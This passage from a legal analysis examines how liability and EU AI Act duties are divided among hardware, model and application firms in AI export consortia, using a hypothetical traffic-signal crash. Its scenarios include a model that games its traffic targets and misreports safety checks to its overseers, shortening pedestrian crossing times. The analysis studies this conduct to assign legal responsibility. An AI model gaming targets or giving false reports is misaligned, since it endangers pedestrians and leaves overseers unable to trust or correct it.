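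Such clauses protect the buyer, and the bystanders generally can't sue on them, though they could still benefit indirectly. If the bystanders recover their €12 million from the city, and the contract required a system that kept pedestrians safe, the city could claim the money from whichever member can pay.

### Applying the tests to an export consortium

Membership of an American export consortium supplies the agreement and common purpose that a joint venture needs, but very little else. A consortium can qualify for the export program before it has any revenue to share, although the International Trade Administration calls a package an "integrated offering", which may sound like one business. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selection brings government support but not an export contract. A sale may also include only some layers of the package, and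 a member that supplies nothing to that sale has a good argument that it took no part in the venture.

The terms of the sale matter more. A single price for the whole bundle is weak evidence of a joint venture if the members receive fixed fees from it, but much stronger evidence if they share the profit. An agreement to share losses would strengthen the case further. Separate contracts with the city, each with its own price, are evidence against a joint venture, as is a chipmaker's membership of several consortia on the same standard terms.

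A shared brand is weaker evidence of a joint venture than it might seem, because the radio station in the drinks case had also put its name to a joint promotion. But the brand can matter to the city, because under the Delaware act a firm that lets others present it as a partner is liable to someone who relies on that presentation in entering a transaction. The city might have signed because of a famous chipmaker's name. The rule doesn't help the bystanders, because they entered no transaction.

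Joint control of releases is probably the most damaging fact for a consortium that wants to avoid being treated as a joint venture. If a committee of all three firms must approve every model update before it reaches the junctions, that committee closely resembles the monthly management team in *Able*. If the anchor member decides alone, the others can argue that they lack an equal right of control. That argument is weaker in Texas, where the court has accepted "some voice and right to be heard" as enough.

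Salesforce's package looks more like a prime contractor's. Stan reports that Kendall Collins, who runs Salesforce's government cloud business, leads the bid, and most of the named technology is Salesforce's own. The outside model developers may be ordinary suppliers, but this is unclear because the published description leaves out how the firms divide profits and decision-making.

If an American court found a joint venture, liability would differ much less across the four variants of the traffic-signal crash. All three firms could be liable for the bad chip, the misaligned model or the missing check, if the bystanders first proved a defect or carelessness. The change would be greatest in variant 4. The venture itself sold the untested combination, so the hardware supplier could no longer avoid liability by showing that its chips were sound. A foreign court might apply its own law to some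 of these questions.

### Checking each other's safety work

The main argument for treating consortia as joint ventures is that members who may have to pay for each other's mistakes have a reason to look for them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the application company's missing check leads to the €12 million crash, and that company can pay only €2 million. A model developer that has to cover the other €10 million faces an expected loss of €500,000. A €50,000 review that cut the chance to 2 percent would reduce that loss to €200,000, so the developer would have a reason to pay for it. If the developer were liable only for its own model, which is sound, the review would save it nothing.

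The argument is sound, but its strength depends on who the members are. A model developer can probably tell whether an application has the required check. A chipmaker is much less able to judge whether a model reports honestly, so it may instead charge more, demand an indemnity or leave the consortium. The incentive also weakens if the application company has plenty of money, because the developer can expect to recover from that company what it paid.

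Another problem is that regular joint safety reviews count as evidence of shared control under the legal test, so a cautious lawyer may advise the firms not to hold them. The West Virginia rule on supervision partly solves this, because a member can take a contractual right to inspect and halt another member's work, as a client would, without having a vote on how the project is run.

Firms can respond more simply by forming a project company with very little money. Suppose the three members give it €1 million and its own employees leave out the safety check. The company owes the bystanders €12 million, and they may never recover €11 million of it. If the application company's own staff did the work, the bystanders could still sue the application company directly. The project company therefore removes the members' liability for each other's mistakes, which was supposed to make them check each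 other.

American courts sometimes disregard a company's separate legal status and hold its owners liable, but underfunding alone often isn't enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had split his fleet among companies that each had two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on the facts alleged. California has been more willing to hold owners liable. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), its Supreme Court said that owners who take an active part in running a company may be liable if they gave it inadequate capital.

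Before signing, a city can require the project company to carry liability insurance large enough for a serious crash and ask the members to guarantee the company's obligations, so that it doesn't have to rely on either case. The insurance is probably more useful to bystanders, since a performance guarantee may cover only what the company owes the city.

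## Duties along the value chain under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires firms in an AI supply chain to test, document and monitor their systems. An authority can fine a firm that doesn't, even if no one is harmed. The Act assigns these duties by role, but the roles only partly match the hardware, model and application layers, and a firm's role can change after the sale.

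### The roles in a consortium

Four roles matter for a bundled system:

- A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges.
- A provider of a general-purpose AI model puts on the market a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their systems.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.
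- A product manufacturer sells a regulated product, such as a medical device, that contains an AI system.

In the traffic-signal case, the application company is the provider of the system and the city is the deployer. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, unless it trained the model only to control traffic signals, in which case it is just a supplier to the application company. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model is not an AI system on its own, because it needs further components such as a user interface. The hardware supplier has none of the four roles.

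Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, make the system accurate and robust, and design it so that it logs events and people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor how the system runs, and assign competent people to oversee it.

Providers outside the EU, including American ones, must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, although most open-source models are exempt. That representative probably also counts as an authorised representative under the Product Liability Directive, so the injured bystanders may be able to sue somebody in the EU over a hosted model.

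### When a traffic-signal system is high-risk

Most of these duties depend on whether the system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights. A system that only analyses traffic flow is outside the category.

The application company might argue that its agent only optimises traffic flow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives this argument some support. It amended the Act in July 2026 to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation. But the exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, as it would at a junction.

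The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) present a bigger obstacle. Under this draft, a system is high-risk only if a member state has identified the body using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience. That directive excludes public bodies for which traffic management is a non-essential part of their general activity, and many cities could argue that this describes them. The same agent could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another. This reading is open to challenge because Annex III refers simply to road traffic, and the word "critical" appears only in the heading and before "digital infrastructure".

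According to the European Commission, a city can require compliance with the high-risk requirements in its purchase contract without revealing its status. The Commission has also drafted clauses for this purpose, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), but describes them as a working document, not its official position.

The draft guidelines also take into account whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An application company that adds an independent limit on the signal timings therefore has a stronger argument that its agent is not a safety component. This encourages a useful safeguard, but it could free the company from the duties to test and document the agent. The rest of this section assumes that the system is high-risk.

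### What the Act requires of a hardware supplier

A firm that only sells chips or servers has no duty under the Act to test them for any particular AI use. Only Article 25(4) might apply to it, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its "tools, services, components, or processes".

Although a chip is a component in the ordinary sense, the recital behind this provision refers to training, testing and integrating models, which suggests that its drafters had software in mind. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, treats a cloud company that hosts models as a supplier of inputs, and warns against imposing high-risk duties on every digital firm further up the chain. A cloud company that sells access to the model is therefore much more likely to need an agreement than a chipmaker whose chips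 reached the application company through two other firms.

Enforcement against a pure hardware supplier also looks doubtful. The Omnibus introduced fines for "providers and operators" that breach Article 25(2) or (4). The Act's definition of an operator covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not component suppliers. If an application company and a chipmaker lack the required agreement, the fine may therefore apply only to the application company.

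### How another firm becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out the current version of each.

Under point (a), a firm becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, as a European partner would by rebranding the application company's traffic system. The firms can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently. Under the Product Liability Directive, however, a firm that brands the system can't use a contract with its supplier to avoid a bystander's claim. An anchor member that sells the package under its own name from the start is the provider even without point (a), because it has had a system developed and markets it as its own.

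Point (b) covers substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after the sale that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the city's engineers retrain the agent in a way the original provider did not plan for, the city may become the provider.

Point (c) covers a change of purpose. If the city buys a general-purpose office assistant that is not high-risk, connects it to the signal cabinets and tells it to keep traffic moving, the assistant becomes high-risk and the city becomes its provider.

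### The first provider's duty to cooperate

Once another firm becomes the provider of a specific AI system, the first provider no longer holds that role for it, but Article 25(2) still requires the first provider to cooperate closely with the new one. The Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, such as for testing. A known tendency to game targets or misreport checks would surely count as a failure mode.

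But the first provider can exclude the whole duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable for a small firm that sells an office assistant and does not want it to control a road junction. It also lets a company avoid telling the new provider about known failures by adding one sentence to its terms. The company would have trouble relying on that sentence if its sales staff were pitching the assistant to traffic departments.

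Article 25(2) applies to the first provider of an AI system, so it doesn't cover a developer that supplied only a model. That developer's duties come from Article 25(4) and Article 53.

### Product manufacturers

Under Article 25(3), a product manufacturer counts as the provider of a high-risk AI system if the system is a safety component of the product and is sold with it under the manufacturer's name. The rule covers products subject to certain EU product laws, such as those on lifts or medical devices. For example, a manufacturer that sells an infusion pump under its own name has the provider's duties even if another firm built the AI that controls the dose.

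Since the Omnibus, Article 25(3) no longer covers machinery, whose AI requirements are now set under its own regulation. The article probably doesn't apply to the traffic system either, because that system is high-risk due to its use in road traffic. The application company is the provider whether or not Article 25(3) applies.

### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the most relevant provision for most consortia. It requires the provider and each supplier to specify in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can fully comply with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies, which removes any doubt that model developers are covered. Unlike Article 25(2), this provision has no opt-out, although a developer can still refuse to sell for high-risk uses.

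The Act doesn't specify what the agreement required by Article 25(4) has to contain, beyond a reference to the generally acknowledged state of the art. Trade secrets make its terms harder to settle. Article 25(5) protects them in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, where developers would most want the protection. A recital does extend the protection to these agreements, but recitals carry less weight than articles.

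Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement, unless they are publishing a general-purpose model. This is odd for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights without contacting the developer, and the Act doesn't specify how the developer and the downloader should reach an agreement. In the American export programme, the firm that supports an open-weight model could sign one, at least for its own work.

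The official text still gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the option of publishing voluntary model terms for these agreements. The procurement clauses mentioned above cover a different contract, between a public buyer and its supplier. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on Article 25, but the Omnibus sets no date for them. The Commission's May 2026 draft on high-risk classification had still not been finalised in September.

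### What model developers must tell application companies

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to firms that intend to build it into their systems, and keep it up to date. The documentation has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own obligations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it suits;
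- the acceptable-use policy and the licence;
- the release date, the means of distribution, the architecture and the number of parameters;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and what a firm needs to integrate it;
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- information about the training data, including where it came from.

Very little of the information that Annex XII requires model developers to give application companies concerns alignment. Developers of the most powerful models must also document their evaluation results, adversarial testing and alignment work, but this requirement is in Annex XI, which covers documentation for the AI Office. An application company can argue that a model's tendency to misreport checks is a limitation it needs to know about, and the general wording of Article 53 supports that argument. However, a developer could cover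 every item in Annex XII without disclosing the tendency.

The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to comply. Developers that sign it agree to give application companies the further information they need, normally within 14 days of a request. Under the Code, national authorities can also obtain a developer's documentation through the AI Office, in particular to check a high-risk system whose provider did not make the model. An authority might therefore obtain information about a model that the application company never saw.

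Open-source developers are exempt from these documentation duties unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

A firm that modifies a general-purpose model may become a model provider itself. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. The firm's duties then cover only the modification. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

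Suppose the developer trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, making the threshold 10²⁵. Fine-tuning the model for traffic with 10²¹ operations would bring the application company to 0.01 percent of that threshold. Storing the weights at lower precision may take almost no training computation.

The threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms some paperwork. But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The compression in variant 4 made the model less cautious while using almost no computation. The application company, as provider of the finished system, still has to test it, but no one has a duty to document the compressed model itself. That would matter if other firms started using the model.

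### Dates after the Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems, including all of Article 25, do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as road traffic, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One stated reason is that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

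Article 53 has applied since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to fine model developers since August 2026. A consortium that sells a traffic system today therefore has a duty to document the model but no duty under Article 25 to agree on anything else.

High-risk systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards, which gives it a reason to launch early and then avoid changing the design. Replacing the model with a better-aligned one could count as a significant change and trigger every duty at once, so a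 company might put off an improvement that would make the junctions safer.

### Fines without compensation

The bystanders can't claim their €12 million under the Act, because it contains no right to damages. They can complain to the authority that supervises the system, which can investigate, order changes or impose a fine. Fines go to public funds, and those the AI Office imposes over an AI system go to the EU's general budget.

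A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so an application company with a turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000. A large provider's fine could exceed the bystanders' losses, but none of it would go to them.

To get compensation, the bystanders must rely on another law, such as the Product Liability Directive, under which a breach of mandatory safety rules can help them prove a defect. They may also have a claim under national law. In Germany, a person who breaches a law meant to protect others can owe them damages, but the courts have not settled whether the AI Act is such a law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and later withdrew it.

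### Whether duties follow control

Supporters of the Act's design would point out that a firm takes on the provider's duties when it takes control of a system by changing it or its purpose. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the duties as passing along the supply chain through required information and cooperation. It says they grow with a system's capabilities and also depend on the setting where firms use it.

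This describes the application layer fairly well, but the model layer less well. A developer that hosts its model can change overnight how every junction behaves. The application company still has the main duty to keep the traffic system accurate and robust, while the developer has to update its documentation. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including adversarial testing and reducing those risks. These duties could cover a model's general tendency to deceive overseers, but probably not shorter pedestrian phases in one city.

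Supervision is also divided. The AI Office supervises an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group provides both, with some exceptions. In a consortium of separate firms, a national authority normally supervises the application company, while the AI Office supervises the model developer. In variant 2, where the cause lies partly in the model and partly in the target it was given, each authority would start with only part of the evidence.

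### Duties that depend on access to the model

The application company might complain that the Act makes it answer for a model it can't inspect. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) supports part of this complaint, arguing that agents widen the existing gaps in knowledge between model developers, system providers and deployers, and that disclosure duties don't solve the problem of responsibility spread over many firms.

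Even without access, the company can set a minimum green time for pedestrians, record the signal phases with separate software and run the agent in a simulated city before selling it. The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, not zero, so the company can often meet its duty by limiting what the model can do.

The application company has more difficulty meeting duties that concern the model's history or inner workings. The Act sets quality standards for the data used to train a high-risk system, but it is unclear how far these extend to a general-purpose model's original training data, which the application company didn't choose. After a crash, the company must report a serious incident to the authority, normally within 15 days, and investigate the cause. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may hold the most useful records.

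The written agreement should solve this, but the application company may have nobody to sign it with. Schnurr notes that a company that reaches a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the developer. An agent may also call on outside services while it runs, such as a search engine whose operator does not know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers if the duty to share information seems uncertain or excessive. The warning is plausible, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project behind the paper and some of them are such suppliers. A small application company with only one suitable developer has little power to insist on good terms.

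The complaint is therefore strongest for training data and incident investigations. It is weaker for the safety of the junction, where access would not always help. A developer can't disclose a failure it hasn't found, and an application company that has the weights still can't reliably rule out that the model will misreport a check.

### The traffic-signal system under the Act

Once the high-risk duties apply, the outcome for the faulty chip in variant 1 is almost the opposite of that under product liability. The hardware supplier made the faulty part but breached no clear duty under the Act. The application company may have breached Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to faults, for example through backups, because nothing in this system checked the timings. A written agreement could have required the supplier to disclose how often its chips make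 silent errors.

In variant 2, the developer breached Article 53 if it knew that its model misreports checks and left this out of its documentation. If it disclosed the problem, the application company should have verified the checks separately. In either case, the application company has to explain the cuts to the pedestrian phases, since a competent risk assessment would have shown that such cuts are an easy way to improve traffic flow. The city had a duty to monitor the agent, but it relied on false reports.

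Variant 3 is simple because the developer told the application company about the necessary check, which is what Article 53 is for, and the application company sold the system without that check.

The Act makes the largest difference in variant 4, where each firm can show that its own part met its specification. Article 9 requires the provider to test the high-risk system before it goes on the market, in the compressed version the city receives. The application company can't claim that testing the combination was another firm's job, whichever firm compressed the model. If the European partner compresses the model after the system is on the market, and the original assessment didn't plan for this, the partner probably becomes the provider and has to assess the changed system itself. The application company would then have to give the partner the documentation, the known failure modes and access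 for testing.

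## Proving which layer failed

In each variant of the traffic-signal case so far, the cause was known. After a real crash, the bystanders might know only that the lights gave them too little time to cross. They would then face two separate questions: whether the system as a whole failed, and which layer failed.

Proving that the system failed is usually easier than proving which layer failed. In an EU claim against the application company, proving that the system failed is enough, because that company is liable for every layer it integrated. To claim against the hardware supplier or the model developer, a claimant normally needs evidence about that firm's own layer. This evidence matters most when the application company can't pay. The application company needs the same evidence to recover its money from a supplier.

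### Chips that make mistakes without an alarm

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. According to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), such errors can get past a computer's error-correcting codes.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, measured the problem on 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests. They paired each faulty server with a healthy one and trained the same model on both. Their software made any two healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference between the paired servers had to come from the hardware.

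The researchers compared intermediate calculations and found errors on 12 of the 15 servers. On the worst server, about 2.9 percent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on another the rate was below one in a hundred trillion. Engineers usually watch the training loss, a running measure of the model's prediction errors. When models were trained from scratch, the loss looked almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, even as the models' weights grew increasingly different.

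The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model on six question-answering tasks. Most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. But on one faulty server, the loss jumped near the end of a task, and the finished model scored zero, compared with about 91 percent for the model trained on the healthy server.

Three other findings would worry anyone investigating a crash:

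- Different answers don't prove that a chip was faulty. In a maths test, a model tuned on one faulty server disagreed with the healthy server's model on 42 percent of questions. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy server produced 57 percent disagreement.
- Looking for the fault can hide it. One server showed errors at every step under light checking but very few when the researchers compared each intermediate calculation, probably because the extra checks reduced the load on its chips.
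- The evidence may not last. The cloud company held the faulty servers only temporarily before repairing them and putting them back into use.

The study covers training, so its error rates can't be applied to variant 1, where the chip fails at a road junction while running a finished model. Training errors still matter for tracing a failure, though. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others do lasting damage. A faulty chip used in training could therefore damage a model that later runs on working chips, and the faulty chip's maker might not belong to the consortium.

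### Compression, changing outputs and scattered records

Compression can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't always make the model less safe. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues applied five compression methods to three models and scored eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as privacy and fairness. Storing each weight in 4 bits largely preserved the scores, while 3 bits reduced them significantly. Moderate compression improved some scores. Proof that somebody compressed the traffic model therefore doesn't show that compression caused the harm. To test that, investigators would need to run the original and compressed versions on the same recorded traffic.

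Even that comparison is difficult if the model's output changes from one run to the next. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group can affect that order. A tiny difference may change one word of the output, and then everything after it can change too.

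In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model with its deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. When the calculations were rewritten so that the number of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. Failure to reproduce the fatal signal timings therefore doesn't clear the model, but a consortium can choose to build a system whose outputs are reproducible. For a road junction, the loss of speed seems acceptable.

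The records are usually spread across several firms. The city's signal cabinets may record what the lights did, while the application company records what it asked the model and what commands it sent. A developer that hosts the model knows which version answered, and the cloud provider knows which machine did the calculation. Investigators need synchronized clocks or a shared request number to connect these records. If the cloud provider deletes its records after 30 days, investigators may be unable to identify which machine was used.

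Ramakrishnan points out that a hosted model can leave records of its use, whereas victims may struggle to show that anyone used a particular open-weight model. This gives developers a reason to release open weights, since doing so leaves less evidence. The problem is smaller in a consortium, where the contract usually names the model, but it could still arise if a package switches between several developers' models.

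### Evidence and presumptions under the EU Directive

Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive helps the bystanders obtain these records. They must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court can then order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that is easy to understand. A developer can't refuse merely by calling its test results a trade secret, although the court can restrict who sees them.

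This duty applies only to defendants, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the bystanders sue only the application company, Article 9 doesn't entitle them to the developer's server logs, so they have a reason to sue every firm that might hold useful evidence. This is expensive for firms that did nothing wrong. Article 9 also doesn't entitle defendants to each other's evidence, because it covers only requests between a claimant and a defendant.

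Under Article 10, the bystanders normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective if any of these applies:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 required it to disclose;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

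Once the AI Act's testing and logging rules apply to high-risk systems in December 2027, breaching either could trigger the presumption about safety rules. The recitals specifically include products that lack legally required logging equipment. Where no law requires logging, a firm that keeps no records has nothing to disclose, and Article 9 doesn't penalise it for having none.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume the causal link. Under Article 10(4), if a case is so complex that claimants face excessive difficulties in proving it despite disclosure, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. According to the recitals, they don't have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

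Most of this helps prove that the system failed. A presumption that the traffic system was defective doesn't establish that its chip or model was, and a claim against a component maker requires a defective component. An expert might put the chance that the crash came from the model at 45 percent, from the application at 35 percent and from the chip at 20 percent. The system would then almost certainly be defective, but no single layer would be more likely than not to have caused the crash. If courts read "likely" in Article 10(4) as more than 50 percent, the bystanders could win against the application company and lose against both suppliers.

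Disclosure is the main exception because it can reveal which layer failed. If a developer withholds its logs and its model counts as a product in its own right, a court could probably also presume that the model was defective.

### The American malfunction doctrine

In American law, section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* allows a court to infer a defect without proof of what exactly went wrong. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and must not have resulted solely from other causes. The New Jersey Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Myrlak v. Port Authority* (1999), after an office chair collapsed under a worker.

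The doctrine suits a claim against the company that sold the whole traffic system, since the bystanders don't have to identify the broken part. It is much less useful against the chipmaker, because the bystanders would have to rule out other causes, including the model and the application, and that requires most of the tracing the doctrine was supposed to avoid.

Ramakrishnan proposes a similar doctrine in negligence for foundation (general-purpose) models. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the injured person's claim that the developer was careless could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, though the jury could still reject it. He also considers a stronger version that would make the developer prove it took reasonable care.

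One proposal suggests two definitions of a malfunction. The first covers behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The proposal also addresses the trouble injured people may have finding independent experts. Many people who understand these models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access.

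One objection is that claimants would investigate less, so the public would learn less about developers' conduct. Ramakrishnan replies that claimants would still look for evidence of serious wrongdoing because it can increase damages. The suits against OpenAI, which allege that it rushed its safety testing, give this reply some support.

His proposal helps once the bystanders have shown that the model misbehaved, but it doesn't help them establish whether the bad timings came from the model, a faulty chip or a mistake in the application. Ramakrishnan is fairly relaxed about opaque technology, since courts can judge a carmaker by its accident rates and release decisions without tracing every calculation. But the accident rate of a bundle reflects several firms' work. To separate their contributions, investigators would have to compare junctions that use the same model on different chips, or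 the same chips with different models.

American courts have also made it easier to prove that a careless act caused an injury. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed too much of a drug. The appeals court held that a judge or jury can infer that a mistake caused the harm if the mistake was careless because it raised the risk of that kind of harm, and the harm then occurred. The bystanders could use this reasoning against a developer that never tested for false reporting, if they can first show that a false report occurred.

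### When several defendants might be responsible

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he hadn't caused the injury, and since neither could, both were liable.

This rule, called alternative liability, does address which defendant caused the harm. But it depends on both hunters having been careless. In a bundle, usually only one firm made a mistake, so the bystanders can't use the rule simply by suing all three. They could use it if, for example, the developer and the application company had each released a faulty update and only one caused the crash.

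The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Somberg* (1975) is closer to what the bystanders need. The tip of a surgical instrument broke off in Henry Anderson's spine during an operation. According to Quimbee's *Anderson v. Somberg*, he sued the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer and the distributor, each on a different legal theory, and the jury cleared all four. The court ordered a new trial and put the burden of proof on the defendants. Justice Pashman wrote that clearing everybody again would be a miscarriage of justice.

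The bystanders could argue that they can't know what happened inside the system, just as an unconscious patient can't know what happened during surgery. But Carabillo (1975), in *Torts*, describes the ruling as one about unconscious patients who suffer injuries unrelated to their treatment, so a court would have to be bold to extend it to traffic lights. The rule can also make the wrong firm pay. In that case, the hospital had owned the instrument for four years and about 20 surgeons had used it, so somebody outside the lawsuit might have weakened it. A broken road sensor that none of the three firms supplied could likewise cause a traffic crash.

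Market-share liability deals with a different gap in the evidence. In *Sindell*, a woman alleged that a drug her mother took during pregnancy had given her cancer, but she couldn't identify the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court refused to extend *Hall* and instead allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay according to its market share unless it proved that it couldn't have made the doses her mother took.

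Market-share liability works because the drug companies sold essentially the same drug with the same danger. Over many cases, a company with 10 percent of sales would pay for roughly 10 percent of the harm. The layers of an AI system aren't interchangeable in this way. A chipmaker with 80 percent of the chip market is no more likely to have caused a particular crash than one with 5 percent, and chipmakers and model developers share no market in which to compare them. The uncertainty is also about which layer failed, since everybody already knows who supplied each one.

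Dividing liability by market share might make sense if several developers had sold models with the same dangerous flaw and nobody had recorded which one was running. The models would also have to be about equally dangerous.

### Making each firm prove its part was sound

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted sites. Each firm in the AI supply chain would be liable for its share unless it showed otherwise. For opaque models, Hilbert also proposes presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable safer design existed.

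A rule like this puts the burden of proof on the firms with the best access to evidence, and gives them a reason to test and keep records. But it treats the layers very unequally. A chipmaker can test its hardware by rerunning calculations with known answers, although this may miss an intermittent fault. A model developer has no test that rules out misbehaviour in every situation, so it would tend to lose when nobody can explain a crash, even if another firm's mistake caused it.

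Hilbert's scheme also grades responsibility by the intentions behind the system's objective, training, deployment and use. This works reasonably well for a badly chosen traffic target, but it helps little with a defective chip, because nobody intended the defect.

The proposal is weakest in variant 4, where every firm could prove that its own part was sound and the bystanders might get nothing. To avoid this, the rule would also have to make somebody, most obviously the integrator, prove that the combination was safe.

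In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, suggested that firms should be jointly and severally liable when they cooperate to provide parts of one "commercial and technological unit" and the victim can prove that at least one part caused the harm but not which. Joint marketing and technical dependence would help to show that the firms formed such a unit. A consortium that sells a ready-made package would very likely qualify.

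The Directive contains no such rule. One would help the bystanders in the 45-35-20 example, because they could collect from any of the three firms without identifying the faulty layer. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticise the group for relying mainly on rules of evidence instead of changing the underlying law. That criticism is somewhat persuasive in variant 4, because no single part is faulty and the issue is who should have tested the parts together.

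The group also proposed that firms build in logging where the risk justifies the cost. If the records were missing, a court could treat whatever they would have shown as proven, as the law firm Hannes Snellman explains. A logging duty seems more useful than a general duty to prove soundness, because a firm can comply with it before an accident.

### Registering who holds each layer

A register could at least identify the firms behind a system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering AI systems as legal objects tied to identified people or companies, with software that checks each action against the applicable legal terms. It lists practical testing of the design as an open question.

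A much simpler register would give a consortium most of the benefit. It would record the model version, compression level, application software and chips used at each junction, and when each of these changed. This would help when a package switches between models, or when a local partner not named in the export proposal modifies the system.

Harmed bystanders can use a register of the firms and component versions in a system to find out whom to ask for evidence, and investigators can use it to rebuild the system and test it. But the register can't show that a chip miscalculated at a particular moment. Linking it to logs that each firm must preserve would be much more useful than adding legal detail to it.

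### Tracing the cause in the traffic-signal case

In **variant 1**, investigators would first need to stop anyone from repairing the server. They could then use Ma and colleagues' method, running the recorded traffic on the suspect machine and several healthy ones. If the software is reproducible and only the suspect machine gives different timings, the chip is almost certainly to blame. If everything matches, the fault may not have recurred, so they would have to repeat the test under the same load and temperature as on the day of the crash.

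If the cloud provider has already repaired the server, the bystanders can still make a case against the application company, in the EU by showing an obvious malfunction and in the United States by using the malfunction doctrine. Their case against the hardware supplier becomes much weaker. National rules on destroying evidence might help if the provider knew a claim was coming.

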